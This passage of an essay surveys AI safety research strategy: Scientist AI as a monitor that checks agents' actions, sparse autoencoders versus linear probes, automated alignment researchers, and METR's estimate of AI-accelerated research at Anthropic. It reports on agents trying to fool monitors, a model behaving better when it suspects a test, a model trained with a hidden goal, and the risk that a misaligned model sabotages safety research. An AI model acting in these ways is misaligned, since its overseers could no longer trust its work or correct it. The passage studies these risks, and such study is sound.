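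So far the market has gone the way Branwen predicted, since the leading companies all sell agents. Some researchers reply that agents still get most of their intelligence from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text that people have already written. On this view, tools and agents will specialise, but both will rely on a large predictive model for most of their thinking. That would make tools more competitive than Branwen expected, but not much safer, because people can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Branwen points out that even GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents well.

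### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious kind of non-agentic system called Scientist AI. According to the paper, dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances, which are ways of acting on the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals and very limited affordances. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. LawZero describes the principle as separating understanding from any preference about how the world turns out.

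The core of the system is a Predictor that estimates probabilities. It should consider every theory that fits the data, instead of relying on the most likely one. For a proposed action,

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data),

where the sum covers all the theories. Suppose the leading theory has a 90% probability and gives the action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while a rival theory has a 10% probability and puts the chance at 30%. The total is about 3.1%. If the safety limit is 1%, the Predictor would block an action that the leading theory alone would have allowed.

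Its training data would also keep claims separate from facts. If a manufacturer writes that its product is safe, the Predictor learns that the manufacturer wrote this, and has to infer from all the evidence whether it is true. A system trained to imitate the manufacturer's text might repeat the claim. Training would also ignore the effects of the Predictor's answers on the world, so the Predictor would have no incentive to give answers that bring about a particular outcome.

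Bengio replies to the argument about competitiveness by saying that Scientist AI can supervise agents, so it doesn't have to replace them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and another part of the system compares the forecasts with fixed safety limits before letting the agent continue. In the earlier example, an AI proposes an action in 6 seconds. If a Predictor took 3 seconds to check each action, the work would be 13 times as fast as it was originally, compared with 1.8 times when a person approves each action.

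A Predictor used this way competes with other monitors rather than with agents. Developers already use ordinary models as monitors, so LawZero has to show that its Predictor catches more dangerous actions for the same cost, or is much harder for an agent to fool. The hardest cases will involve agents more capable than the Predictor. If the Predictor is properly uncertain about unfamiliar plans, it will block many good ones, and customers will complain.

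*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents LawZero's formal argument about scale: the constraints that make the Predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. If that is right, pressure to improve accuracy would also make the system safer, and the alignment tax could be low. But the argument depends on training that approximates the right probabilities closely enough, and only experiments on large models can establish whether it does.

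The guarantees cover misalignment that arises inside the Predictor, but the paper acknowledges that people could use it as part of an agent. For example, a company could ask it to estimate the profit from each of a thousand possible actions and automatically carry out the most profitable one. The Predictor would have no goals, but the whole system would pursue profit. Branwen's argument suggests that somebody will do this unless a law or the system's owners prevent it.

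LawZero's main published results are theoretical. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for other companies' systems, and aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Large developers seem unlikely to build a non-agentic Predictor while they earn money from agents, so outside funding probably makes a real difference. The work would also be hard to delay until AI systems can do it, since one use for a trustworthy monitor would be to check what those systems produce.

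### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find out what a model represents internally. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal language and the colour blue, so looking at the numbers one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is meant to rewrite each list as a combination of a few features that people can understand.

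If x is one of these lists, the autoencoder calculates

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c.

Here f holds the strengths of the features, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second step uses the features to rebuild the original list as closely as possible. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero. With a suitable λ, an autoencoder with 65,000 features might use only 50 of them for any one word.

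In 2024 Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened that feature, the model brought up the bridge in almost every answer. Many people hoped that similar features would reveal deception or dangerous intentions, and the method quickly became one of the most popular in interpretability research.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of autoencoders on a practical task: recognising harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests that the detector had not seen in training. The team compared autoencoder features with a linear probe (a weighted sum of the numbers in x) trained on labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples.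 One that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap with the probe.

Probes also did worse when the team gave them the autoencoder's reconstruction, x̂, instead of x, which suggests that the reconstruction left out information that mattered for the task. OpenAI found a related problem in 2024 with an autoencoder of 16 million features. When researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with the reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Larger autoencoders reconstruct activity better, but even one this large still lost a lot of information.

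The DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. It said the autoencoders remained useful for some purposes but were unlikely to transform interpretability, and it suspected that the field had invested too much in them. In December 2025 the team described a broader shift away from trying to understand models completely and toward methods it could test on practical problems.

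Probes, a simpler method, displaced sparse autoencoders here, but only for tasks where researchers already know what they are looking for. This is because a probe needs labelled examples. An autoencoder can find things nobody thought to label, and later work has mostly used it for this. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that training a model on bad advice in one narrow area could make it misbehave much more widely, and used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for a "misaligned persona" that helped explain the change. Anthropic found features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 related to suspecting that a situation was a test. When researchers suppressed some of these features, the model behaved worse, which means its good behaviour in tests had partly depended on that suspicion.

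The method also relies on a model's internal activity, so it could still be used if training changed and models stopped writing out their reasoning, although researchers would have to train a new autoencoder for each model. It doesn't make the model any less capable, which removes one obstacle to adoption. Large companies have already paid for the biggest autoencoders, and Google released a new collection for its open Gemma 3 models in December 2025, so an outside researcher probably adds more by finding uses for these than by training a slightly better one. Language models already write most of the labels for features, so labeling is at high risk of full automation.

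### AI systems that do safety research

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and Anthropic has since tried a version of this. *From Paper-to-Agent to AI Scientist* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. That problem is a small-scale version of the one people would face in supervising systems more intelligent than themselves.

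The experiment measured success by the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the weak supervisor's score, c is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and s is its score after training on the weak supervisor's answers. If w is 60% and c is 90%, a PGR of 0.97 means that the strong model reached about 89%. Claude's methods achieved 0.97, for a total cost of about $18,000.

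The methods that automated researchers found did not work when Anthropic tried them on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The automated researchers had a clear score and could easily test ideas against it, and Sutton would expect search and learning to outperform other approaches under those conditions. But the methods they found may have suited the particular models and data in the experiment. For safety research, a high score matters only if the methods also work on the systems people will use, and checking that took a separate test.

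### METR's assessment of Anthropic

How soon AI can take over more of this work depends on how much it already speeds up research. METR studied this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff and AI use. They estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving compared with March 2024 to October 2025:

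| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding back further progress. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

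Others dispute how much of this was due to AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on language models points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up like this until late 2025. If both reasoning models and AI doing research had sped up Anthropic's progress, one would expect its pace to have doubled twice. Each company's pace doubled only once, so Anthropic may have got the benefit of reasoning models later. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025.

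Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but attributes less than half of it to AI. In his model, Anthropic would have increased R&D compute by the same factor as AI increased its effective labour. Labour then accounts for 55% of the joint effect and R&D compute for 45%, so AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to 44%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, identifies the model's weakest assumption, that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last. If compute gets more expensive as Anthropic uses more, the company would have added less of it, and AI's share would be larger.

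The same disagreement affects estimates of how much faster individual researchers work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, because algorithms are only one source of progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and AI speeds up only the labour, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to roughly ten times because good ideas get harder to find. But if experiment compute had grown in step with labour, researchers would have needed to work only two to three times as fast, before that adjustment.

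Forecasters had expected AI to speed up AI research much less than it has. In the spring, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold speedup of Anthropic's staff was very unlikely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had predicted that overall progress would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. By July, Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had calculated that researchers were getting more than twice as much done, based on an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merged each day. If well-informed forecasters can be this far off over a few months, a plan that depends on AI taking over safety research in a particular year is risky.

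Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the central findings. According to Bot Mutiny, the evaluators had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part before the evaluators reached a conclusion. The assessment therefore can't show whether AI was speeding up safety research as much as capability research.

There are two reasons to think it was not. The acceleration was measured on well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and much safety research doesn't consist of such tasks. Compute also limits what AI labour can achieve. In Tadepalli's model, a team whose effective labour grows tenfold progresses ten times as fast if its compute also grows tenfold, but only 3.5 times as fast if its compute stays the same. A company could give both kinds of researcher the same AI assistants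 and still widen the gap between them through how it allocates chips.

### Whether people should still do the work

Suppose a safety project would take a researcher four years, and in two years an AI system will be able to do it in a month. Starting now would seem pointless, because the AI would finish almost two years sooner. The researcher might do better to spend those two years on something else, or on preparing data and experiments for the AI to use.

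This assumes the AI arrives before the result is needed. But a model that can do good safety research can probably do good capability research too, and its developer's rivals will have similar models. A company would have to assign much of its new research labour to safety just when that labour could do most to extend its lead. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The period in which AI can do safety research but isn't yet dangerous may be short, and competition makes it harder to use that period well.

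People also need a way to tell whether the AI's work is right. Suppose automated researchers produce 200 safety results a month, of which 20 contain a serious error. If people have time to check 20 results chosen at random, they will find about two of the errors and miss the other 18. If earlier research had produced an automatic test that caught 80% of errors, only four would remain. Some errors could also be deliberate, because a misaligned model could produce research designed to make its successors harder to control.

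Research on checking AI is therefore a good choice for people now. For example, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and then asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, the only team without access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Exercises like this show which methods work when the right answer is known, and researchers could also use them to test automated auditors.

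AI systems will still overtake much human work. They are already good at improving a score by trying many small variations. Deciding whether the score measures anything important is harder to automate, and the failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 shows why that judgment matters. Some people may also need to do ordinary research before they can judge it well, even if a machine could have produced the same results.

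### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction that an approach will be overtaken can come true because people believe it. Suppose a method would work after 80 researcher-years, and each of ten funders will pay for ten researcher-years as long as success looks likely. A prominent researcher then predicts failure, and three funders leave. The other seven pay for only 70 researcher-years, and the method fails. The prediction looks correct, but the method would have worked without it.

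Neural networks were nearly abandoned before they succeeded. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple networks, and interest and funding fell for years. A small group, later including Bengio, kept working on the approach, and it eventually beat the methods that had replaced it in speech and vision. The methods Sutton counts as winners had therefore once looked like failures. More funding in the 1970s might not have helped much, though, because computers were far too slow for the networks that succeeded later.

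Companies could also abandon readable reasoning partly because they expect to. If a company expects to switch to models that reason in numbers, it has little reason to pay for research on monitoring written reasoning. Without that research, monitoring works less well, so the company loses less by switching. Scientist AI has a similar problem. Investors who are sure that agents will win won't pay for a large Predictor, and LawZero can't prove them wrong without one. Google's release of new autoencoders after it changed priorities has the opposite effect, because it lets outsiders continue the research without paying for the training.

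Ignoring a forecast can do just as much harm. Sutton calls speech and game researchers' efforts to build human knowledge into their systems "a colossal waste". A student who began a doctorate on hand-designed image features in 2009 would have been about halfway through in 2012, when a neural network won the main image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The student's knowledge of statistics and experimental design was still useful, but expertise in hand-designed features lost most of its value within a few years.

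Funders can bear this risk more easily than researchers can. If each project has a 30% chance of lasting value and the projects succeed or fail independently, a funder who backs 20 has a 99.9% chance that at least one lasts. A researcher who spends a decade on one project has a 70% chance of producing nothing that lasts. In practice the projects aren't independent, because a single change in how companies train models could make every method that relies on written reasoning useless. A funder therefore needs methods that depend on different assumptions.

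Researchers can reduce their own risk by comparing a method with a simple alternative early, on a task that matters, and deciding beforehand what result would make them stop. DeepMind ran this kind of test when it compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes. Several large teams had already spent years on sparse autoencoders by then, and the test could have been run much sooner.
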